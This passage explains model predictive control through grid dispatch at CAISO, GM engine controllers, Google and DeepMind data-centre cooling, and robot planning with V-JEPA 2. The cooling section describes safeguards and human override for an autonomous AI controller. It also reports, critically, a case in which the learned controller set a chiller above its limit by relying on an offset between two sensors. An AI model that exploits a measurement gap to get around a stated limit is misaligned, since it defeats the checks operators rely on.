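Dispatchers can also order a plant to start, stop or change its output, which CAISO calls an exceptional dispatch. They may do this in an emergency, to support voltage, or to test equipment. They may also do it because the software's model of the network is incomplete or wrong, or because the optimization is too slow for the situation. They enter each order into the software so that later plans account for it.

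CAISO records the reason for every exceptional dispatch and reports publicly on these orders, whereas people in a refinery can forget that an operator has tightened a limit.

The tariff also lets operators override the order in the penalty table when reliability requires it. They may cut low-priority exports by hand before an official emergency. An exporter can therefore use the published penalties to predict what the software will do, but can be less sure what will happen in a crisis.

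### The outages of August 2020

On the evenings of 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States, CAISO told utilities to cut power to customers in rotation. Hundreds of thousands lost power for about an hour at a time, according to Greentech Media's *Final Analysis of California's August Blackouts Yields Few Surprises*. CAISO was trying to prevent a collapse that could have spread through the western grid.

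California's governor asked CAISO, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and the California Energy Commission to find the causes. They published a preliminary report that October and a final one on 13 January 2021 (CPUC, 2021). CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* found "no single root cause", and CAISO announced that the final report confirmed the initial findings. The three organizations had partly written the rules they were examining, but CAISO's market monitor also investigated the events and found faults in CAISO's process.

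Part of the problem was a physical shortage. The heat raised demand above what California had planned for. Planners had also paid too little attention to the hours after sunset, when solar output is gone but air conditioners are still running. *Market Conditions, Issues and Performance* (2020), a presentation by CAISO's monitor, adds that a weather-related outage had cut transmission capacity from the Pacific Northwest by about 650 MW. Several large gas plants also failed suddenly. LexBlog's summary of the preliminary report puts the weather-related gas outages at 1,400 to 2,000 MW.

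However, the monitor found that the total gas capacity out of service was not unusually high. The capacity that utilities had reserved in advance was not unusually scarce during the cuts either. Most of the reserved plants were available, which supports the conclusion that the planning targets were too low for such a heatwave.

The other part of the problem was in the day-ahead market, where electricity retailers bought too little power for the next day. The market therefore cleared against a demand that was lower than the real one. Traders' convergence bids hid the gap. These are purchases or sales with no physical power behind them, which the trader later reverses at the real-time price. A sale of this kind can make supply look sufficient when it is not. Sellers had also scheduled large exports.

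CAISO's residual unit commitment program should have caught this. It runs after the day-ahead market closes, compares the available supply with CAISO's own demand forecast, and starts more plants if necessary. According to LexBlog's summary, an earlier change had inadvertently stopped the program from detecting the missing demand and the effect of the virtual supply. Its results ended up "reinforcing the signal that more exports were supportable", according to the preliminary report, as quoted in Greentech Media's *Report Cites Planning, Market Failures at Root of California's Rolling Blackouts*.

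A hypothetical example can separate the two kinds of cause. Suppose plants and imports can deliver 98 units of power, and real demand will be 100. Retailers bid for only 95, exporters schedule 6, and traders offer 3 units of virtual supply. The day-ahead market balances, with 101 units on each side. The next evening, demand and exports together require 106 units, but plants and imports can deliver only 98, so the grid is 8 short.

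A working check would have compared the forecast of 100 plus the 6 exports with the 98 units of real supply. It could then have refused the exports, cutting the shortage from 8 units to 2. In this example, the market's schedule caused 6 of the 8 missing units, and a lack of power that no software change could have fixed caused the other 2.

The market faults therefore arose mainly in the day-ahead process and in how its results carried over into real time. The day-ahead optimizer solved the problem it received, but the bids understated demand, and the program meant to correct them was faulty. By the evening, the five-minute dispatch, which looked about an hour ahead, had few options left.

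CAISO suspended convergence bidding from 18 to 21 August. According to CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020), slides from 9 September, an export has day-ahead priority only up to the amount scheduled in the residual unit commitment. The current penalty table makes the same distinction, setting $1,250 for exports with such a schedule and $1,150 for those without one.

### Changes in 2026

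In April 2026, FERC accepted further tariff changes for a redesigned day-ahead market that other western grids can join. The utility PacifiCorp planned to take part from the launch on 1 May, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Amendment* (2026). CAISO and market participants had identified the need for these changes during simulations and workshops in 2025. The redesign makes such simulations more important, because a mistake in the day-ahead program could now affect several grids at once.

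Another proposal concerns the data the software receives after customers lose power. Suppose demand is 100 units, supply is 98 and operators cut off 2. Measured demand is now 98, which hides the violated constraint from the software, so it may calculate an ordinary price during an emergency. That low price gives neighbouring generators less reason to send power and large users less reason to save it.

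According to Friedrich (2026), in *BOSR Update*, CAISO proposes to fix this by counting the disconnected customers as unserved demand in the 15-minute and 5-minute markets. Prices would then reflect the full 100 units. The 5-minute market would also put a price on using emergency reserves after utilities have prepared to disconnect customers. Market participants broadly support the first change but disagree about the second. The Western Energy Market's Governing Body has primary authority over the proposal and tentatively plans to decide on 20 October 2026. CAISO has postponed a broader redesign of shortage prices to a later phase.

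## Car engines and the choice between solving on board and solving in advance

An MPC in a car engine has a few hundredths of a second for each optimization and nobody reviewing its decisions, whereas California's grid software has five minutes and a dispatcher who reviews the result. The engineering company ABB (2016) points out that embedded MPC, which runs on a small computer inside a product, typically has no user who could intervene. A refinery operator can take over one valve and leave the rest to the controller, but a driver can only press or release the accelerator.

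General Motors (GM) and the software firm ODYS developed a model predictive controller for turbocharged petrol engines that GM planned to produce from 2018. *Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues, 2018) describes its design.

### A controller for four actuators

A turbocharger uses exhaust gas to drive a compressor, which pushes more air into the engine. The GM controller adjusts the throttle, the wastegate (a valve that lets exhaust bypass the turbocharger's turbine) and the timing of the two camshafts that open the intake and exhaust valves. It coordinates these four manipulated variables so that the engine delivers the desired torque with as little fuel as possible. It needs measurements or estimates of the torque and of the air pressure in the intake manifold, which feeds the cylinders.

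Engines are nonlinear, but GM and ODYS fitted several linear models to engine data instead of using a nonlinear model. They built a linear MPC controller on each model, and the software switches between these controllers as operating conditions change. A Kalman filter estimates the quantities that have no sensor by combining the model's predictions with the latest measurements. The controller then solves an optimization problem at every sampling instant.

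Engineers still do part of the optimization in advance. They define fuel-efficient resting positions for the actuators, and the controller takes these into account, much as a refinery controller uses preferred values for its inputs. According to Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Automotive Applications of Model Predictive Control*, engineers may find it difficult to write a measure such as fuel consumption directly into the objective, but they can usually find an indirect one. In one hybrid car, for example, the MPC used the battery as a buffer so that the engine could change its output gradually. This controller was simple enough to run in a prototype vehicle and still saved a significant amount of fuel.

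Jin, Long and Pisu (2018) patented a design of this kind for GM in *Model predictive control systems and methods for increasing computational efficiency*. Long also co-wrote the paper on the production controller. The patent explains how the parts could fit together, though it doesn't prove that GM's cars run the same code. The driver's request becomes a torque target, the MPC chooses positions for the air actuators, and simpler modules turn those positions into electrical signals. Other modules control the spark and fuel injection. With four actuators and three planned steps, the optimization problem has only 12 unknowns.

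A carmaker has to use one model for thousands of engines that differ slightly and age differently, whereas a refinery's engineers fit their model to one unit. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) lists manufacturing variability and ageing as sources of significant model uncertainty. Bemporad and his co-authors report that the GM controller handles differences between parts, noisy measurements and changing ambient conditions, and that it improves fuel economy over more classical controls. They developed the controller, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

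### Why the worst case matters

In figures from around 2014, the IEEE Control Systems Society describes engine computers with processors slower than 60 MHz and a few megabytes of flash memory. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky say the hardware is this limited because it has to work at temperatures from −40 °C to +50 °C and because carmakers avoid the cost of a new processor for one controller. The controller therefore has to fit the processor they already use.

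GM's patent mentions a limit of about 25 milliseconds for finding a solution. A 60 MHz processor completes 1.5 million clock cycles in that time, whereas it would complete 3.6 billion in the minute a refinery controller has. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, the crankshaft makes one and a quarter turns in 25 milliseconds, so the engine's state will have changed if the solution arrives much later.

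Engineers cannot rely on the average solving time. Suppose a solver misses its deadline once in 10,000 runs. A refinery controller that runs every minute would be late about once a week, and could usually wait a few more seconds for the answer. An engine controller that runs every 25 milliseconds would be late about 14 times an hour in each car.

The solving time varies because the solver must determine which limits restrict the best plan. A common type, the active-set solver, guesses which limits apply, solves the problem with those limits treated as equalities, and revises the guess until the answer is consistent. Each revision is an iteration. MathWorks' *Use Suboptimal Solution in Fast MPC Applications* warns that nobody can predict how many iterations a constrained problem will need, and that the number can change dramatically from one control interval to the next. When a driver suddenly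 presses the accelerator to the floor, several actuators may reach their limits together, so the solver may need the most iterations when the torque has to change fastest.

MathWorks recommends measuring how long one iteration takes and then capping the number of iterations. If an iteration takes half a millisecond and the solver has 10 milliseconds, the cap is 20. After the twentieth iteration, the controller applies the best plan it has found. Whether this unfinished plan stays within the limits depends on the solver. Some methods start with a plan that meets the limits and improve it. Others start with the plan that would be best if there were no limits and remove the violations one by one, so stopping early may leave some.

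With a nonlinear model, engineers can also limit the computation at each sample by having the controller improve its plan only once, then continue from the improved plan at the next sample. *In-Vehicle Realization of Nonlinear MPC for Gasoline Two-Stage Turbocharging Airpath Control* uses this method, called the real-time iteration scheme. The researchers ran the controller on prototype hardware in a modified production car, on a dynamometer and on a test track.

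### When the solver does not finish

If the solver in the GM patent fails or runs out of time, the controller returns to the plan the solver started from. This is the best plan if limits are ignored, which the patent calls the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) solution. The controller then changes any command an actuator cannot carry out to the nearest value it can. For example, if the throttle opens from 0° to 90°, the controller sends 90° when the plan calls for 120° and 0° when it calls for −15°.

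This always produces a possible set of actuator positions, but it ignores the other limits and the way the actuators affect one another. Take an imaginary engine with two actuators, whose scaled settings a and b produce a torque of a + b and a pressure of a + 2b. The setting a can be at most 8, and the pressure should not exceed 20. If the driver requests a torque of T, the controller minimizes

(T − a − b)² + 0.1a² + 0.2b²

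where the last two terms are the cost of using each actuator. Without limits, the best settings are a = 0.625T and b = 0.3125T. The table compares the clipped version of this plan with the solution that a solver would find if it finished.

| Torque requested | Method | a | b | Torque | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | clipped | 8 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| 16 | solved | 8 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| 24 | clipped | 8 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 23 |
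| 24 | solved | 8 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

At a request of 16, clipping delivers one unit less torque than the engine could, because the second actuator does not compensate for the first. At a request of 24, clipping delivers more torque than the solver would, but it exceeds the pressure limit. If the pressure must stay below 20 even when the solver fails, the car needs another mechanism to enforce that limit, just as a refinery furnace has a separate shutdown system.

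A single clipped plan may do little harm, because the solver runs again at the next loop. But according to the patent, the solver may fail for an indefinite number of loops in a row. The engine then runs on a fixed rule with clipping, and the driver may notice only slightly weaker acceleration.

The controller could also fall back on the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility, which reuses the remaining steps of the previous plan. But that plan was computed for the previous torque request, and the driver may have just lifted off the accelerator. The clipped plan at least responds to the new request.

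### Solving every problem before the car leaves the factory

Engineers can avoid running a solver in the car by calculating the controller's answers in advance. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) developed a way to do this for every state the controller might meet, for MPC with a linear model, a quadratic objective and linear limits. The result, called explicit MPC, is a set of regions of possible states, each with its own linear formula for the actuators.

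For the one-step heater controller from the first section, the stored law has only two regions. If y is the temperature and u the present fuel flow, the law is

- if 2u − y is at most 7.5, the new fuel flow is 5 − 0.4y + 0.8u
- otherwise, the new fuel flow is 8

(This leaves out the lower limit on fuel, which the heater never reached.) After four steps of the earlier calculation, the temperature was 8.83 and the fuel flow was 8. That makes 2u − y equal to 7.17, so the first formula applies and gives 7.87, the same value the optimizer chose. The law reproduces all the other moves with one comparison and a little arithmetic.

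For the heater, the stored law is the same as clipping. The imaginary engine needs a third region:

| Torque requested, T | a | b | Active limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 12.8 | 0.625T | 0.3125T | none |
| 12.8 to 15.2 | 8 | (T − 8) ÷ 1.2 | first actuator |
| above 15.2 | 8 | 6 | first actuator and pressure |

In the middle region, the second actuator has to make up for the first, so b rises more than twice as fast with the request as it did before, an adjustment that clipping misses.

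To find the middle region, the engineer assumes that the first actuator is at its limit and the pressure is not. With a fixed at 8, setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives b = (T − 8) ÷ 1.2. The assumption holds for T between 12.8 and 15.2. Above that range, the pressure, 8 + 2b, would exceed its limit of 20. Below it, reducing a to less than 8 would lower the cost, so the actuator would not be at its limit. The full calculation repeats this for other combinations of active limits until the regions cover every state for which the problem has a solution.

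With two measured quantities the regions are polygons, and with more they are the higher-dimensional equivalents. The formulas agree where two regions meet, so the actuator commands do not jump at the boundaries. The car's computer only has to find the right region and evaluate its formula. Engineers know the number of regions before they install the control law, so they can calculate the longest time a lookup can take. The survey *Explicit approaches to constrained model predictive control* (2004) lists high reliability and low software complexity as further advantages.

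*The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* states that the stored controller inherits all the stability and performance properties of the original, so it inherits the original's flaws too. If the designers had left out the terminal constraint for the car approaching the wall, the stored law would still make the car coast at 22 m from the wall. Engineers could at least discover before the first drive that the table has no entry for 12 m.

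### The same actions from two different devices

Suppose a solver controls one engine and a stored law controls an identical one. If both controllers use the same model, objective and limits, and the solver always finishes, the engines' sensor readings and actuator positions will match apart from rounding. The first section used the heater to make the point that behaviour alone may not reveal an optimizer. The 2002 result therefore extends that point to controllers whose actions depend on many limits in complicated ways.

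If the objective rewards the wrong thing, or the model overestimates an actuator's effect, both engines receive the same wrong commands. So if run-time optimization is dangerous because of the actions it selects, the table computed in advance is dangerous for the same reason.

An inspector could tell a controller that solves on board from one that uses solutions computed in advance by looking inside it. The solver's running time usually changes with the number of active limits, though a designer can hide this by making every calculation take equally long. Changing a stored weight or limit is a more direct test, because the solver would act on the new value at the next loop.

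Precomputed MPC chooses exactly the same action as MPC solved on board, because its stored law comes from solving the equations for whole regions of states at once. A neural network trained to imitate a planner, as in the hybrid that LeCun proposes, learns from examples and may choose a different action from the planner in states between those examples.

### What the stored law gives up

If the imaginary engine's first actuator starts to stick, the software may have to lower that actuator's limit from 8 to 6. With a solver, this changes one number. At a torque request of 16, the solver sets a to 6 and raises b to 7, for a torque of 13. The old table still gives 8 and 6, and cutting the first value to 6 leaves a torque of 12. Recovering the lost unit of torque requires a new table. Engineers can include the limit as an extra input when they first calculate the law, but this usually adds regions.

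The flexibility matters in GM's patent, where the software can adjust the limits on actuators and outputs while the engine is running. Changes to the weights are mainly a problem during development, when engineers try many settings in a test cell and on the road and have to recalculate the regions and their formulas after each change. Another patent, *Configurable automotive controller*, describes a general template for a precomputed controller in an engine computer, so that engineers can avoid long changes to the software code.

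Memory is often the greater obstacle. The 12 unknowns in GM's example allow 3¹², or 531,441, combinations of limits, counted in the same way as for the refinery column. Most never occur, but the count omits limits on outputs such as pressure. If the law for each region uses ten measured or estimated quantities to set four actuators, it contains 44 numbers, which take up 176 bytes in single precision. Two megabytes of memory would hold about 11,000 such laws, with no room left for the region boundaries or any other software. GM's controller would also need a separate table for each of its linear models.

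The data for an on-board solver grow much more slowly. The type of solver named in the GM patent uses a square table with one row and one column for each limit. With 60 limits, the table has 3,600 entries and takes up about 14 kilobytes. Because the table is symmetric, the computer can store only about half of it.

Precomputed MPC therefore suits a small problem whose limits and weights stay fixed. For a larger problem, or one whose limits change during operation, an on-board solver is usually better, provided it has a deadline and a tested fallback.

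### How carmakers came to solve on board

Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky trace some of the first work on MPC in cars to the mid-1990s, including a controller for an engine's idle speed. Car computers were too slow to run MPC, so researchers usually tested such controllers only in simulation. Precomputed MPC let them test several in real vehicles, including a refined idle-speed controller about 12 years after the first and a controller for the air path of diesel engines. Faster algorithms then allowed ordinary car computers to solve quadratic programs directly.

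Shell's engineers had followed a similar sequence, storing a simple rule in the 1970s and adding a quadratic program in the 1980s. Alberto Bemporad took part in both stages of the automotive version, co-authoring the 2002 paper and the paper on GM's controller.

GM and ODYS developed a second controller for production starting in 2018. According to *Supervisory Model Predictive Control of a Powertrain with a Continuously Variable Transmission* (2018), it coordinates the transmission ratio and engine torque to deliver the axle torque the driver requests while optimizing fuel economy. In 2021, the turbocharger maker Garrett described its quadratic-programming solvers as "in mass production".

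These statements come from the companies that developed the controllers. They are good evidence that on-board optimization moved beyond research vehicles, but they do not establish how many cars built in 2025 or 2026 use it. Outsiders also cannot easily learn how often the solvers fail, because an engine that falls back on a clipped plan for a fraction of a second leaves them nothing to investigate, unlike California's blackouts, which led to public investigations.

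ODYS now offers a software library that also accepts neural networks as prediction models. In MathWorks' *ODYS Embedded MPC*, the company promises a predictable worst-case running time and very low memory use. A bound on the running time does not make the network's predictions accurate, however. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky suggest partly data-driven models for processes that are hard to describe precisely, such as combustion and battery charging, but advise engineers to be careful when using MPC with such models.

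## Data-centre cooling at Google with a learned model

Google has tried learned models on two parts of its data-centre cooling. On the server floor, its researchers fitted a linear model to a few hours of measurements and used it for model predictive control. In the plant that supplies the cold water, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and a program then searched for the best settings.

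### The server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) describes a data-centre floor with many dozens of air handling units. Each unit draws in hot air from behind the servers, cools it with cold water and blows it into the aisle in front of them. The manipulated variables are each unit's fan speed and water valve. The main controlled variables are the temperature of the cold aisles and the pressure difference that keeps air flowing past the servers. The disturbances are the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. The controller uses the median reading from each local group of sensors, so one failed sensor has little effect.

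In the existing system, each unit's PID loop held the air leaving the unit a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water. Because the loops worked independently, some units could do very little while others ran at full capacity, and a layer of hand-written rules had to rebalance the load.

The new model predicts conditions 30 seconds ahead as a weighted sum of the latest disturbances and the last five readings and settings. Each prediction uses only nearby equipment (for a cold-aisle temperature, at most the six closest units). Because the floor repeats the same layout, similar locations share weights. If 50 units shared weights, three hours of half-minute steps would give 18,000 examples instead of 360.

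### Learning from random moves

Refinery engineers typically spend 5 to 15 days on step tests. Lazic and colleagues instead varied all the fan and valve settings at random for three hours. At each step, they changed every setting by a random amount, up to a fixed maximum because large changes can wear out the hardware. They also kept each setting within a safe range based on past operation. For example, if a valve's range was 20% to 80%, a random change of +4 percentage points would move it from 78% only to 80%. For a site without past data, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

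These limits apply to each setting separately, so they do not rule out a bad combination, such as several neighbouring units with slow fans and nearly closed valves. A conference reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) asked whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points during this phase. The published paper describes only the limits on the settings.

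Google already had plenty of data from the PID loops, but a good controller hides the effects that a model needs to learn. Suppose the air leaving a unit is warmer than the incoming water by

h − 0.1v

degrees, where h depends on the heat from the servers and v is the valve opening in percent. A PID loop that holds the difference at 5 opens the valve to 30% when h is 8, to 50% when h is 10 and to 70% when h is 12. In its records the valve moves a great deal and the difference is always 5. A model in which the air is always 5 degrees warmer than the water, whatever the valve does, fits these records perfectly. An optimizer using that model would save water by closing the valve to its minimum, say 20%, and with h at 10 the difference would rise to 8. Random valve moves at constant heat would have revealed the valve's real effect.

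Lazic and colleagues tested this by running the MPC for about a day with each of three models. The first was trained on the three hours of random moves, and the second on a week of PID records, which is 56 times as much data. The third was trained on three hours in which the controller always chose the best move according to its current model. The table compares only readings close to target.

| Data used to fit the model | Share of readings close to target | Cost of control |
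|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random moves | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| 1 week of PID records | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of moves that looked best | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The incoming water was warmer during the third test, but comparing periods with similar water temperatures and server loads gives the same ranking. The PID records did not cause a failure as severe as the one in the example, but they produced a worse controller than the much smaller set of random moves.

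### The objective and the saving

At every step the controller minimizes

Σ [ q·(controlled variable − target)² + r·(setting − minimum setting)² ]

over all the units and all the steps of its plan. The first part corresponds to the output error in a refinery objective, and the second represents the cost of fan power and water. Hard constraints limit each setting and how far it may move in one step. Temperature and pressure have no limits of their own in this problem, only targets, so the safety margin depends on where the engineers place the targets.

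To compare the controllers fairly, Lazic and colleagues gave the MPC the same kind of temperature target as the PID loops, ran it for one day, and compared the results with those from a week of PID control. They again used only readings close to target, which made up about 74% of the data for each controller.

| Incoming water | Server load | Cost with PID | Cost with MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20.5 °C | up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
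| above 20.5 °C | up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| up to 20.5 °C | above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| above 20.5 °C | above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| all conditions | | 142.2 | 116.7 |

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) gives the overall cost reduction as 17.9%, but this figure measures the reduction in the objective's squared terms, not in money. Squaring exaggerates the benefit of sharing work evenly. Two units running at 10 and 0 above their minimum add 100 to the sum, while two both running at 5 above it add only 50, even if both pairs use the same power.

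In dollars, the MPC cost 6% less than the PID loops when both had the same kind of target, and 9.3% less when the MPC controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. Lazic and colleagues attribute the potential saving partly to coordinating the units and partly to running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, much as better control lets a refinery move its target closer to a limit. They say a precise estimate of the saving would need longer experiments.

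### From recommendations to direct control

DeepMind's first system used neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three groups of networks. One predicted the building's average future power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not break an operating limit. Data-centre managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

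The 40% in the title is the reduction in cooling energy at one live site when staff turned the recommendations on. Evans and Gao show a typical day of this test but do not report how many days it lasted or how they allowed for the weather. They also report a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, which uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, that reduction would save 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the building's total energy.

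Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could carry them out itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud receives the sensor readings, predicts the effects of many possible actions and sends the best permitted ones back to the data centre. The local control system then checks them and carries them out.

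Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but explain only some of them, so the right-hand column below is partly inferred.

| Safeguard | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates, which eliminate low-confidence actions | choosing an action because the network's prediction for it is wrong |
| Two checks on each action, against operators' limits in the cloud and against the local system's own limits | a faulty calculation or instruction from the cloud |
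| Continuous monitoring for broken limits | an approved action that turns out differently from the prediction |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | harm while waiting for a person to react |
| Smooth transfer during the switch | sudden changes to the equipment |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | old instructions remaining in force after a lost connection |
| Conventional rules as a backup | a plant with no controller after the AI is switched off |
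| Human override at any time | problems that the automatic checks miss |

The first safeguard resembles the confidence index in the 1990s product that switched from a neural network to a linear model. The local check adds protection because it does not depend on the network's predictions, but a faulty sensor that both rely on could defeat it, as with a furnace's shutdown system.

Google also restricted the new system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings for more safety. Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%, compared with the sites' performance before AI control. Other changes at the sites may have contributed to this improvement. The earlier 40% figure uses a different measure and baseline, so the drop from 40% to 30% does not show how much the safeguards reduced savings.

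### Two commercial buildings

The 2018 post gives few technical details. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives many more about a later system with a similar core algorithm. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested that system on the chiller plants of a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

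Every five minutes the program generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes, and the spread of their predictions serves as an estimate of uncertainty. The program keeps a combination only if

average prediction + spread ≤ limit

for each upper limit. With a limit of 45°F, it would keep an action with a predicted temperature of 44.5 and a spread of 0.3, and reject one with a prediction of 44.2 and a spread of 1. It usually chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the spread as a penalty. In 5% of its decisions, it explores, favouring promising actions about which it is uncertain.

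Luo and colleagues call the building system reinforcement learning and contrast it with MPC, which they say needs a detailed physical model of each building. Google's own server-floor MPC did not need a detailed physical model. The building system differs more clearly from MPC in that it searches for a single action instead of a sequence, and it learned its predictions from records in which some controller kept acting afterwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the building tests as reinforcement learning, but does not count Google's data-centre cooling unless a public primary source rules out predictive control.

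The building networks had the same trouble with past data as the server-floor model. Trane's rule-based controller had used many of the same settings throughout, so early networks made accurate predictions that did not depend on the actions, and they would have been poor guides for an optimizer. The engineers wrote tests of cause and effect, such as whether predicted energy use fell when the plant ran one chiller instead of two at low load. They accepted a larger average prediction error if the network passed more of these tests. They also excluded Trane's records from training, although these were about ten times as plentiful as the program's own. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes the field for rarely connecting prediction accuracy to actual energy savings.

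Writing the constraints was also hard. The facility managers could recognize unacceptable situations but had never had to list them all in advance. The final system had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get penalty values for soft constraints from the managers, so they filtered out actions instead of weighing violations against energy use. Sometimes the filters left no action, and control returned to Trane's rules. Control also returned to them if a violation exceeded its tolerance, and a Trane operator then had to flip a switch to resume AI control.

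In one case the program set a chiller to 47°F, although the supply water was not supposed to exceed 45°F. The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply, so the main sensor showed 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement that the program discovered. But a constant difference between two sensors is not enough to tell which one is wrong. If the main sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been 2°F over the limit.

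The savings were 9% on the campus and 13% in the complex. Each test lasted three months, with the program and Trane's rules controlling the plant on alternate days. The researchers removed the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. Trane's rules had been retuned beforehand, so they were a stronger baseline than the rules at an average plant. However, the program saved less in hot weather and at high load, and both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the saving over a full year with a hot summer might be smaller.

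### What made learning manageable

Temperatures in these systems change slowly, so the server-floor controller could take up to 30 seconds to find a plan and the building program up to a minute, compared with the 25 milliseconds in GM's engine patent. The building program had only 12 settings to choose, but a coarse grid of them still gave about 10 million combinations before it applied the constraints. Luo and colleagues left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

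Dense sensors gave the researchers frequent measurements of both energy use and the conditions they had to maintain. The conventional controllers could run the plants unaided, so they could take over promptly if the learned controller performed badly. This also let the researchers compare the learned and conventional controllers on alternating days.

Even so, a few hours or months of data contain few rare events. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a controller used for a long time may need to explore again when equipment drifts or unusual conditions arise, but they did not test this.

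### Reports since 2025

Meta trains its controllers in a physics-based simulator rather than on live sites, so early random moves cannot overheat servers, although errors in the simulator can still cause the controller to make mistakes. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reported that one pilot region used 20% less energy for supply fans and 4% less water. Meta expected the method to work in its future data centres, which it was redesigning for AI. But most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), so the fan savings are a poor guide to what a learned controller could save there.

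*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a production data centre. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from past operating records, so such records can sometimes be enough despite the problems Google's researchers had.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what another operator would save. It notes that the industry still cites Google's 40% figure nearly a decade later. Savings were 6% to 13% in the Google tests with the most detailed published comparisons, which took place on the server floor and in the two commercial buildings.

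## Robots that plan with learned world models

Google's cooling programs predicted temperatures, pressures and energy use, which engineers can name and measure. A robot that works from a camera has no such variables, so its planner can instead use a representation, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. LeCun favours the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts the representation of the next image instead of its pixels. It can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

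In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, used a JEPA to control robot arms. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of video of an arm that people operated remotely. These recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or its outcome. The team called the resulting system V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

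### From a camera image to a movement

The planner receives the current camera image, the measured position of the gripper and a goal image, which shows the desired result. The encoder turns each image into 360,448 numbers. An action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The planner looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimize

E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

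Here z represents the current image, s is the gripper's position, and P is the predictor's estimate of the representation after the last action. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between P and the representation of the goal image.

To find a low value, the planner uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples actions and concentrates on the best ones. Suppose the arm only has to move 6 cm to the right, and the predictor correctly predicts where each move will end. One round could go like this:

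1. Draw eight moves from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 cm: −5, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7.
2. Predict the result of each move and measure its distance from the goal: 11, 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 1.
3. Keep the best three moves: 3, 5 and 7.
4. Fit a new bell curve to them, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.6, and use it for the next round.

V-JEPA 2-AC samples 800 candidate plans in each of 10 rounds and keeps the best 10 each time. The arm carries out the mean of the distribution fitted in the last round, the camera takes a new image, and the planner starts again. The robot experiments used a horizon of one action, and planning each action took 16 seconds on one graphics card.

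Unlike the quadratic program in a refinery, this search may miss the best plan. If the best candidates are split evenly between passing 4 cm to the left of an obstacle and 4 cm to the right, their mean goes straight into it. Later rounds will usually settle on one side, but not necessarily the better one. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) add in *LeWorldModel* that the method becomes harder to use as the number of possible actions grows.

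### Results on real arms

Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million recordings. Assran and colleagues trained it further on the full dataset from which their 62 hours came. The table gives average success rates.

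| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

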